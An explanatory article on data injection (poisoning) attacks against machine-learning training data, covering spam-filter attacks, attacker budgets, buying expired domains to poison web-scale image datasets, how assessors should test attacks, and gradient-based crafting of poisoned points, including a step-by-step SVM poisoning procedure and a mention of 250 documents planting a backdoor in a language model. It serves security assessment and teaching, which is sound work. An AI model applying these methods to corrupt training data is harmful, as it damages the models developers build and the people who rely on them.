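# Data injection attacks: how crafted training points raise a model's error or bias its predictions

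## What a data injection attack is

In a data injection attack, someone adds crafted examples to the data a machine-learning system learns from, without changing the examples already there. The attacker wants the trained model to make more errors or to give particular answers. Often the attacker does not need to break into anything, because many systems learn from material that strangers supply, such as emails, product reviews and web pages. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that opening a user account can be enough if the system trains on user data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) also describes a passive route, in which the attacker leaves corrupted material on the web and waits for someone to scrape it.

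### Training, and why an added example matters

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a simple spam filter, these might be one weight for every word. Training means choosing the parameters using examples, each of which pairs an input (the text of an email) with a label ("spam" or "legitimate"). A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is on one example, and is near zero for a good answer and larger for a worse one. The training procedure looks for parameter values that minimize the average loss over all the examples. The developer then measures the error on test examples not used in training, because the model must work on new inputs.

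An attacker can influence the model because training minimizes the average loss over all examples, including those the attacker supplied. Training can therefore make the model's answers slightly worse on the clean data (the examples the attacker did not supply) if this reduces the loss on the injected points enough to lower the average.

Suppose a model is a single number that summarises 100 measurements, and the measurements average 0. If the loss is the squared distance between that number and each measurement, the best choice is the mean, 0. If an attacker adds three values of 50, the mean rises to 150/103, or about 1.46. If nothing limits the size of a value, the attacker can put the mean anywhere. For example, adding one value of 10,100 to the original measurements moves it to exactly 100. Some real learning algorithms are just as vulnerable. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a single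 poisoned point can in some cases change a model arbitrarily.

The result depends heavily on the loss, though. With absolute distance in place of squared distance, the best summary is the median. Before the attack, the median lies midway between the 50th and 51st values in order of size; afterward, it is the 52nd. Unless the clean values are very sparse in the middle, the median barely moves, and it moves by the same amount whether the three added values are 50 or 50 million. This is because every point pulls equally hard on the summary under absolute loss, whereas a point's pull grows with its distance under squared loss.

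Attacks on larger models have the same structure, which Steinhardt and colleagues describe as a game. The game starts with n clean examples. The attacker adds further points, the defender trains a model on all the data, and the defender's loss is the model's loss on new data. The attacker can influence the model's parameters only by choosing points, which makes the most damaging points hard to compute for most models.

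### Injection and its relatives

A data injection attack is a form of data poisoning in which an adversary inserts samples into the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term "data poisoning" to any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, distinguishes the two methods by the attacker's access, since injection is possible without access to either the existing training data or the learning algorithm.

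Modifying existing training data requires more access than adding to it. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) considers modification perhaps the less realistic threat, because the attacker must already have compromised the defender's database. Modification fits better where the owner of some images alters them before release so that nobody else can usefully train on them. The two settings also produce very different results. An attacker who modifies data can alter every example, whereas injection leaves the clean examples in the training set, where they limit the effect of the added points. A large effect from modified data is therefore poor evidence about injection.

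Label flipping, in which the attacker gives examples wrong labels but leaves the inputs unchanged, can be either modification or injection. Changing the labels on records the defender already holds is modification, while submitting a new photograph of a dog labeled "parrot" is injection. Readers who see the term in a paper have to check whether the attack leaves the original clean data unchanged.

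Other attacks leave the training data unchanged. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term "logic corruption" for tampering with the learning algorithm. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send parameter updates to a central server. A malicious participant can send a false update that no real set of examples would have produced, which NIST classifies as model poisoning.

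A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a trigger. Experiments on language models have shown that injected points can plant a backdoor, but the attacker also needs some control over the inputs after training to trigger it. Prompt injection puts hostile instructions into text that a trained model reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes its effect as transient, whereas the effect of poisoning persists. In power engineering, "false data injection" usually means forged sensor readings that mislead operators about the present state of a grid, and it doesn't involve a training set.

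### Two ways of stating a budget

An attacker's budget is the most points that the attacker can insert. Papers state it in two ways that look alike. The injection ratio, ε, divides the number of injected points by the number of clean points. The poisoned share, λ, divides the number of injected points by the number of all training points, injected ones included. To convert:

λ = ε / (1 + ε) and ε = λ / (1 − λ)

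Adding three values to 100 gives ε = 3% and λ = 3/103, or 2.9%. If an attacker adds as many points as there are clean ones, ε = 100% and λ = 50%. In the example of the mean, λ is more useful because the mean moves by exactly λ times the injected value. With an injected value of 50, the mean moves by 1.46 when λ = 3/103 and by 25 when λ = 50%.

Confusing ε with λ is harmless for budgets of a few per cent, but not for larger ones. If "30% poisoned data" is measured against the clean data, ε is 30% and λ is 23%. If it is measured against the whole training set, λ is 30% and ε is 43%. Lu and colleagues and Steinhardt and colleagues measure against the clean data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses a percentage of the training set. Some papers give the number of poisoned points instead, which is closer to the attacker's effort when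 each point requires a fake account or a sent email.

### The first attacks, on spam filters

In 1993, before any working attack existed, Kearns and Li published a theoretical bound on the error an adversary can cause by controlling a fraction of the training set. Practical work began with spam. By 2004, many email programs learned what each user considered spam from the words in past messages, and spammers had started to pad their mail with innocent words. Most of them were trying to get a single message past a filter that was already trained. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) asked how the padded messages would affect the filter once users trained it on them.

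Stern and colleagues took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages and added 102 words, drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, to every spam message. Precision, the proportion of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. In a version of the filter that discarded uninformative words, it fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. The filter still caught all the spam, but it threw away much more legitimate mail. The test favored the attacker, who controlled all the spam, about 17% of the messages. Stern and colleagues thought that a real attack would need all the most active spammers to cooperate, and that any of them would do better by defecting.

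In one test on a spam filter, a large number of injected messages did not make up for a lack of careful design. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, sent the filter spam messages whose bodies each held one random eight-letter word, to dilute the evidence attached to every genuine spam word. The attack, which Graham-Cumming called impractical, took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through, and it made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

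Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did far more damage with 101 messages. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could send email that the victim would later use for training, and could write anything in the body but not in the header, but could not stop the victim from labelling the message as spam. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, its raw score is 5/55, or 0.09, which is good evidence of legitimate mail. Adding 101 spam messages that contain the word raises the score to about 0.68, which is evidence of spam.

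The attack does this to a whole vocabulary at once. Each attack email contains either an entire dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list proved more effective because it includes slang and common misspellings. With 101 emails built from the Usenet list added to 10,000 training messages (about 1%), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would give up on it.

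The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the attack emails are very long. Nelson and colleagues report that when 204 attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original training mail combined.

The most damaging email was easy to find here because SpamBayes scores words independently, and adding a word to the attack email can only raise the spam score of future mail. The best attack therefore includes every word that might occur. The search is harder for most models. For support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, Biggio and colleagues had to compute gradients in 2012 to find damaging points.

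### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The dictionary attack is indiscriminate: it tries to raise the error over all test inputs. Nelson and colleagues also built a targeted attack, which tries to change the prediction on chosen inputs and leave the rest as they were. A company bidding for a contract, say, might want a rival's offer to land in the customer's spam folder, and so would send spam full of the rival's name, products and staff. Against an inbox of 5,000 messages, 300 such emails changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the target messages when the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in them. (That is an ε of 6%, though the paper prints 16%.)

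An attacker may want errors on a group of inputs, such as all those that share certain features, rather than on every input or a single email. If the model predicts a quantity rather than a class, the attacker may want to push the number up or down. Fake users can also submit ratings to make a shop recommend a particular product. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug company that wants a study to identify an irrelevant trait as a cause of disease so that it can advertise a medicine.

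Sources don't name attack goals consistently. Indiscriminate attacks are also called availability attacks, because a model with enough errors is unusable. However, Nelson and colleagues use "availability" for any attack that makes a spam filter block legitimate mail, even a single message, while NIST puts targeted poisoning under "integrity". In practice, indiscriminate attacks are easier to notice than targeted ones, because routine accuracy checks reveal a large rise in overall error but generally miss one wrong answer on one chosen input.

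Cinà and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into three main parts: the clean training data, the model (its type, its training procedure, perhaps its parameters) and the test inputs. A "white-box" attacker knows all three. Attackers who know less can collect similar data, train a stand-in model, use it to compute their attack points and hope that the points also work on the real model. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker fully knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

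Knowing the training data provably helps an attacker in at least one case. Deng and colleagues studied LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful input features. They compared an attacker who sees the training sample before choosing which points to add with one who knows only the distribution from which the sample will come. For suitable data, the first attacker is strictly stronger. In some of their experiments, though, an attacker who knew 20% of the data did not do much better than one who knew none of it.

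The feasible set for an injected point consists of the inputs and labels that the data format and the defender's filters allow, such as images with pixel values in a fixed range or documents made up only of permitted words. In the example of the mean, a filter that discards every value above 10 would limit the three-point attack to a shift of 0.29 instead of 1.46.

An attacker may be able to add training points without choosing their labels. In malware detection, for example, attackers can upload files to the services that collect them, but antivirus software assigns the labels. Such an attacker needs clean-label points, whose labels look right to a human checker. With the spam filter SpamBayes, an attacker whose messages are all labeled as spam in training can easily make the filter associate ordinary words with spam, so that it blocks legitimate mail. Getting spam delivered is much harder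 for this attacker, as Graham-Cumming's 341,700 messages suggest. Nelson and colleagues expected that an attacker who could get messages into training as legitimate mail would be far better at getting spam through.

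## Deciding which attacker to test against

Before crafting any points, an assessor has to decide how many points the attacker can insert, what the attacker knows, and which errors count as damage. These decisions largely determine the result. For example, a model that looks safe when the attacker supplies one training example in ten thousand can look highly vulnerable when the attacker supplies a third of the data.

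### How much outsiders have been able to insert

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten public image datasets an outsider could control. Each dataset lists the web addresses of images, with a caption or name for each, and users download the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

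For $1,000, the share rises to at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.10% of the similar dataset COYO-700M, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller 2014 collection of celebrity faces. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, about 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

Buying an expired domain amounts to injection, because the domain would otherwise return no image. The buyer can't change the captions, which narrows the feasible set. To test whether this restriction protects the model, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they got the model to misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. In a second experiment, with the same number of images, they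 made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks are targeted, so the results don't show how poisoning 0.00025% of the dataset could affect overall accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched two datasets for images that had changed after their domains got new owners. The only match in the first dataset belonged to a domain reseller serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of its more than 4 million domains with altered images.

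These prices are from 2023, and access has changed since then. Six of the ten datasets now have integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. Three large datasets that were released after the first version of the study had no such check.

Text collections have a similar weakness. Carlini and colleagues showed that a malicious edit to Wikipedia can survive in the copies that developers train on, even if moderators remove it from the live site within minutes. However, text posted online may not reach a model, because developers first extract the text from each page and then discard whatever their quality filters reject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models these losses explicitly, which earlier work had not done. For an assessor, the budget is the number of points that survive, which can be much smaller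 than the number the attacker posted.

Attackers have also tried to skew classifiers through user reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts on Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Such false reports give the attacker training messages labeled as legitimate mail, which Nelson and colleagues' attacker lacked in their attack on SpamBayes. Bursztein doesn't give the share of training data that the reports made up or their effect on the filter, so these attempts are evidence that outsiders try this, but not of how much data they can insert.

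The evidence on malware detection has the same gap. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had generated many variants of a single file and submitted them to VirusTotal, a virus-sharing platform, within a short time. Some of the variants would not run, but they still counted as that ransomware. The entry does not identify any classifier that learned something false as a result. In a research demonstration, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues got antivirus products to label harmless files as malicious, so an attacker who can't choose labels directly may still have some influence over them.

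### Poison Fountain and its imitators

Poison Fountain, a project that a group of activists launched in January 2026, is an attempt at an indiscriminate attack. It offers website owners corrupted data to pass on to the crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The members, who according to an anonymous source work for major US AI companies, write that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

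By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement to make future chatbots too unreliable to use. Some newer tools redirect crawlers to Poison Fountain's feed or package bad code for public repositories.

Nobody has shown how much effect any of this has had. When Poison Fountain launched, Landymore could not tell how many websites would join in or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. In November, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which follows the output of three such tools toward a training corpus, noted that nobody had measured that output before. It describes the effect on models only as a possibility. Poison Fountain promises a practically endless supply of bad data, but this doesn't determine the attacker's budget, because crawlers and filters control how much gets in. The project is good evidence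 that people with technical skill want to poison training data, but it doesn't support any particular value of ε.

### Training data or a page the chatbot looked up

Some widely reported cases of "poisoning" probably involved no training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and summarise what they find, so a false page can change an answer within hours without changing the model's parameters.

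The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented article on a personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later, he explained in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The chatbots almost certainly looked the page up, because a day is far too short for a developer to collect a new page, train a large model on it and release the result. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents this as a case of poisoned training data.

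AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and that the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine repeated the claim for a while. The product summarises search results, so this episode also doesn't show that any model trained on the posts.

An assessor can tell the two apart by switching off the chatbot's web access and asking again. The chatbot can still repeat the claim if it learned it in training, but not if it only read the page. The distinction matters for the budget because a looked-up page doesn't have to compete with clean data. One page may be enough if the search engine ranks it highly, and neither ε nor λ describes that situation.

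### Turning access into a budget

For most systems, the assessor has to work out the attacker's budget from how the system collects data. Suppose a spam filter trains on 1 million messages and its operator accepts at most 20 reports from each user, the kind of cap that Bursztein recommends. An attacker with 200 accounts can insert 4,000 messages, so ε = 0.4%. Without a cap, the attacker can keep submitting reports for as long as they are willing, so the assessor should test much larger values of ε.

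It is safer to test a range of budgets than a single guess. Many experiments use budgets that would be enormous on the open web. Lu and colleagues, for example, chose ε = 3% to represent an attacker with limited access, which is about 300 times the share of LAION-400M that $60 could buy. But for a shop that trains on 1,000 customer reviews, 3% is only 30 reviews.

The assessor should record the number of injected points as well as the ratio, because some kinds of damage may depend on the number. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cites a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model.

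### What the attacker knows

Lu and colleagues tested a training-only attacker, who knows everything a white-box attacker knows except the test data, which developers often keep private. They found that existing attacks based on the training data alone were weak and often failed against deep neural networks.

The training-only attacker is a sensible worst case to test first. If this attacker does little damage within the budget, someone using the same method with less knowledge probably won't do more, but someone using a better method might. Ruling out every attack within the budget requires a mathematical proof, however many attacks have failed.

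How realistic the worst case is depends on the system. It is fair to assume that an attacker knows all the clean data when the dataset is public. Carlini and colleagues' attacker, for example, needs only the published list of web addresses. An attacker is much less likely to know all of a company's private email. In that case, the assessor can run a second test, crafting the points against a surrogate (similar data, a stand-in model, or both) and then adding them to the real clean data.

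Replacing the data and the model with surrogates in separate tests shows which of them is worth keeping secret. If the attack works just as well with surrogate data but fails with a surrogate model, keeping the data private offers little protection against it. The surrogate data should not overlap with the real training set, because the attacker would then know part of that set.

In all these tests the attacker needs held-out examples, separate from the final test items, to judge whether a candidate point does harm. Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the training images for the attacker and kept the standard test images for the final measurement. If the attacker tunes the points on the test items, the result applies to a white-box attacker and may overstate the damage on new inputs.

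### Which errors count as damage

The obvious measure of an indiscriminate attack is the fall in accuracy on the test set. It helps to give the error rate too, because a drop in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, while a drop from 70% to 69% increases it by about 3%.

An overall average can hide the errors that users care about. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. If only a tenth of the test messages were legitimate, that would add at most 3.6 percentage points to the overall error, which could seem tolerable even though the filter would be unusable. The assessor should report the error separately for each class and for any group of inputs that an attacker might target. Small groups need extra test items because a group that makes up 2% of a 1,000-item test set has only 20 items.

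Overall accuracy generally doesn't reveal targeted attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that it doesn't reveal backdoors either, because the test data doesn't contain the trigger. The assessor instead needs to measure the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, counting only inputs that the clean model gets right, and the change in accuracy on everything else.

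Some inputs are much easier to flip than others, so a single success is weak evidence. Benchmarks of single-input attacks therefore average over many targets.

### The test and its baselines

The test is a set of training runs that differ only in what the assessor adds to the clean data. The assessor adds the same number of points in every run except the first.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
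| Clean data only | Gives the error without an attack |
| Clean data plus copies of clean examples with random wrong labels | Shows what ordinary mislabeling does |
| Clean data plus random points from the feasible set | Shows what meaningless extra data does |
| Clean data plus crafted points | Shows what the attack does |

The assessor uses the whole clean set each time, trains every model from scratch with the real system's procedure, and measures them all on the same test items. The assessor then repeats each run with several random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

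The clean set has to stay the same because removing clean examples does harm of its own, and an attacker who can only inject points cannot remove them. If the assessor replaces clean examples with injected ones to keep the total constant, half the clean data is gone at λ = 50%. The model may get worse because it has less clean data to learn from, and the assessor will wrongly attribute that damage to the injected points.

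Using the whole set matters because small training sets seem easier to poison, even at the same ratio. Lu and colleagues ran two earlier attacks on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. With ε fixed at 3%, both attacks became less effective as the training set grew. One plausible reason is that a small clean set leaves more of the model's parameters loosely determined, so added points can move them more easily. A test on a subsample may greatly exaggerate the danger to the full system.

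Much of the older literature is hard to compare. Lu and colleagues found that papers differed in what the attacker knew, how they formulated the attack and how large the training set was. One attack on support vector machines used 100 clean examples, a later attack on neural networks used 1,000, and another used all 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ε of 3% means 3 poisoned points in the first case, 30 in the second and 1,800 in the third. Some papers also reduced the task to two classes, such as dogs and fish.

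A small training set also makes it hard to see how long the attack would take at full scale. Many methods compute poisoned points one at a time, which is manageable for 30 points. Lu and colleagues took the attack that had used 1,000 examples and ran it on the full MNIST task. It took 239 hours against a simple neural network and 2,153 hours (about 90 days) against a convolutional network, a type designed for images. It lowered their accuracy by 0.37 and 0.09 percentage points, respectively.

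Training from scratch guards against a different mistake, which is judging an attack by a model that hasn't finished training. While searching for damaging points, the attacker usually keeps a working copy of the defender's model and updates it a little whenever the points change. Some earlier attacks updated it by only one step at a time, so the copy may perform badly just because it is undertrained. A deployed model normally trains until its loss stops falling, and by then it may have recovered much of its accuracy. Lu and colleagues therefore discard the working copy and train a new model on the clean and injected points together, with the same procedure that produced the clean model.

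Comparing an attack with a simple baseline shows how much the crafting contributes. Without one, a reader would credit the whole drop in accuracy to optimisation. Lu and colleagues included a label-flip baseline, which changes labels by a fixed rule, again at ε = 3%. On MNIST it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 92.35% to 90.83%, a drop of 1.52 points. The best attacks they tried lowered it by 2.79 points, so flipping labels, which takes no computation, achieved more than half of that.

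Flipping labels hardly affected the neural networks. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.13% to 99.12%, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set. Comparison with this baseline still showed that one elaborate attack was weak. After 13 hours of computation, that attack left the simple network at 98.07%, slightly above its clean accuracy of 98.04%, while flipped labels had lowered it to 97.99%. Lu and colleagues' own attack, which follows gradients through the defender's training, lowered accuracy by 1.50 points, clearly more than flipping did.

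Adding random points can slightly help a model, as Graham-Cumming's random words did. If random points do as much damage as the crafted ones, the damage comes from the model's sensitivity to any extra data rather than from how the points were crafted.

### How large a drop has to be

Suppose the clean model gets 900 of 1,000 test items right, and a model trained with the injected points gets 890. The assessor has run each once. Accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, but another 1,000 items of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy p measured on n items, it is

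SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the clean model, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 points. For the other model it is 0.99 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.95² + 0.99²) = 1.37 points

The observed drop is 0.73 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is compatible with both serious damage and none. Reducing the standard error to half a point, which would make a one-point drop just distinguishable from noise, would take about 7,500 test items per model.

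The assessor can measure the drop more precisely by testing both models on the same items and counting only those on which they disagree. Suppose the attack breaks 35 answers that were right and fixes 25 that were wrong. The net loss is still 10, and the standard error of the difference is about √60/1,000, or 0.77 points, so the drop is 1.3 standard errors and still within noise. If the attack had broken 10 answers and fixed none, the standard error would be about 0.32 points and the drop would be about three standard errors, well outside noise.

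Comparing one model trained on clean data with one trained on data containing the injected points can't show whether those points or the random seed caused the change, because two models trained on identical clean data with different seeds can easily disagree on dozens of test items. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one run of each kind, seed variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 points. With five runs of each, it falls to 0.32. Extra seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from a small test set, because every model is tested on the same items.

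Lu and colleagues repeated their own attack three times. On MNIST, the drops ranged from 1.11 to 2.79 points with a standard deviation of at most 0.07, so the random seed is unlikely to explain them. They report no standard deviation for label flipping, and its one-image effect on the convolutional network is indistinguishable from zero.

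## Finding the most damaging training point with gradients

To craft a damaging point, an attacker has to predict how training on it will change the model. Trial and error is too slow for most data, because each candidate takes a full training run to test and even a small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values to adjust. Instead, the attacker can use calculus to work out, from one trained model, how a small change in each value would affect the test loss, then change all the values at once in the direction that raises the loss.

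### The bilevel problem

The attacker looks for the injected points that maximise the loss on test examples, given that the defender will train on the clean and injected data together. For one injected point with input x and label y, the problem is:

maximise L(θ̂(x)) over every x in the feasible set,

where θ̂(x) is the θ that minimises Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ℓ((x, y), θ)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the clean examples, θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one example and L is the loss on the test examples. θ̂(x) stands for the parameters that training produces when the injected point has input x. The label usually stays fixed, because a label such as "spam" can't change by a small amount. If there are several injected points, the sum includes the loss on each one.

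Finding the most damaging training point is a bilevel problem because it has one optimisation, training, inside another. The attacker controls the training point x, which affects the test loss L only by changing the model's parameters. In practice, the attacker computes L on their own held-out examples, often called validation examples.

### Deriving the gradient

When training finishes, the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, so its gradient is zero:

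Σᵢ ∇θ ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) + ∇θ ℓ((x, y), θ̂) = 0

The symbol ∇θ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter. Now suppose the attacker moves x slightly and the defender retrains. The left-hand side changes directly, because the injected point's loss depends on x, and indirectly, because the parameters move. The total must still be zero after retraining, so the two changes cancel:

H · dθ̂/dx + ∇x∇θ ℓ((x, y), θ̂) = 0

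H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the parameters. Solving for dθ̂/dx and applying the chain rule gives the gradient the attacker needs:

dL/dx = ∇θL(θ̂) · (−H⁻¹) · ∇x∇θ ℓ((x, y), θ̂)

- **∇θL(θ̂)**, the test-loss gradient, measures how much the test loss changes when each parameter changes.
- **−H⁻¹**, minus the inverse Hessian, measures how far the parameters move in response to a given pull. If the training loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, they barely move. If it is nearly flat, they move a long way.
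- **∇x∇θ ℓ**, the mixed derivative, measures how the injected point's pull on the parameters changes when the point moves.

A training point does the most damage when it shifts parameters that the rest of the data constrain only weakly and that strongly affect the test loss.

The formula requires a smooth loss, training that reaches a minimum, and an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all three requirements. Deep networks generally don't, so attacks on them need further approximations.

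### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts y as w · x, so its only parameter is the slope w. The loss on each point is ½(wx − y)². Ten clean points all have x = 1 and y = 1, which gives a slope of 1. The attacker adds the point (3, −3), and the slope becomes

w = (10 × 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (10 × 1² + 3²) = 1/19, or about 0.053

To find out whether a different x would do more damage, the attacker holds y at −3 and uses the formula. The Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, 10 + 9 = 19. The gradient of the injected point's loss with respect to w is x(wx − y). The derivative of that with respect to x is 2wx − y, which equals 6/19 + 3 = 63/19. So

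dw/dx = −(1/19) × (63/19) = −63/361, or about −0.1745

This model is simple enough to check directly. With y = −3, the slope is w = (10 − 3x)/(10 + x²), and differentiating at x = 3 gives (−3 × 19 − 1 × 6)/19², which is also −63/361.

If the test examples look like the clean ones, the test loss is ½(w − 1)² and its gradient is w − 1 = −18/19. Multiplying by dw/dx gives dL/dx = 0.165. The result is positive, so the attacker should increase x.

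The prediction is accurate only for small moves. For x = 3.1, the gradient predicts a slope of 0.0352, and retraining gives 0.0357. For x = 3.5, it predicts −0.035, and retraining gives −0.022. An attacker therefore takes a small step, retrains, computes a new gradient and repeats, a procedure called gradient ascent.

The injected point has much less effect when there is more clean data. With 1,000 clean points instead of ten, the Hessian is 1,009 instead of 19. Adding (3, −3) then lowers the slope only to 0.982, and dw/dx shrinks to −0.0088, about a twentieth of its former size.

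### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used gradient ascent to craft points against a support vector machine (SVM). SVMs train with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin, and increases linearly for the others. Because neither part of the loss has curvature, the Hessian formula doesn't apply directly.

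Biggio and colleagues differentiated the conditions that a trained SVM must satisfy. Training gives each example a weight between zero and a fixed maximum. Correctly classified examples outside the margin get zero and don't affect the model. Examples on the margin get a weight in between, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary get the maximum. If the injected point moves slightly and every example stays in its category, the examples on the margin must remain exactly on it. This requirement gives a set of linear equations for how the SVM changes as the point moves.

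The attack works as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
3. Update the SVM to include this point.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's input.
5. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the validation loss almost stops rising.

The attack maximises the hinge loss rather than the number of errors because the error count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The steps must be small because the equations stop holding once a training example changes category. The starting point also matters, because the attack stalls if the injected point's own weight falls to zero and it no longer affects the SVM.

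For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to distinguish handwritten 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s, or 4s from 0s in MNIST. Each SVM had 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs they show, a single injected point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The initial 2–5% already includes the effect of the mislabeled copy from step 2, so the rise came from moving the point, not from flipping its label. The attack altered the images in recognisable ways. For example, it straightened the bottom of a 7 labeled "1" until it looked more like a 1.

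These were illustrative runs rather than averages. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over many random training sets, the error rose steadily with the share of injected points but varied a lot between runs. They attributed the variation to the small training and validation sets.

The small training set also makes the attack look more powerful than it would be against a typical system, because 100 examples can't determine all 784 of the SVM's pixel weights and one injected point equals 1% of the clean data. MNIST has about 12,000 training images for a pair of digits, so the same ratio would take about 120 injected points, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that even those would do less damage.

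The attacker in this experiment also knew the training data and chose the label. Biggio and colleagues call the first assumption generally unrealistic and the second an important practical limitation. The computed point may also be impossible to create. An attacker can turn pixel values directly into an image, but a list of word statistics may not match any email that someone could write. The limits on the input can also determine which point the attack finds. In a two-dimensional test with a linear SVM, the damage kept growing as the point moved outward, so the attack stopped only at the corner of the permitted region.

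### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

The inverse Hessian makes the exact gradient hard to compute for larger models. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, which is about 615,000 entries for 784 parameters and a trillion for a million parameters. The time to invert the Hessian grows roughly with p³.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided building the full Hessian by using only gradients and Hessian-vector products, which come from multiplying the Hessian by a list of numbers. A computer can calculate such a product without storing the Hessian, with about as much computation as a few gradients take. The attacker needs only the inverse Hessian multiplied by the test-loss gradient, and can find this through repeated Hessian-vector products. The result is a list of p numbers, which the attacker can reuse to judge many candidate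 points against the same trained model.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. The estimated change is −H⁻¹ times the gradient of that example's loss, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses them to trace a prediction back to training examples. An attacker can use the same formula to estimate, without retraining, how adding a new point would affect the model.

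The estimate can be poor when the new point is a large part of the data. In the worked example, the Hessian before the attack is 10, and the gradient of the new point's loss is 18. The formula predicts that the slope will fall by 18/10 = 1.8, but it falls by 18/19, or about 0.95. The formula overestimates the fall because it leaves out the curvature that the new point adds. With 1,000 clean points, the prediction is 0.0180 and the true fall is 0.0178. Influence functions are most reliable when each point has little effect, so an attacker who finds a very powerful point should check it by retraining.

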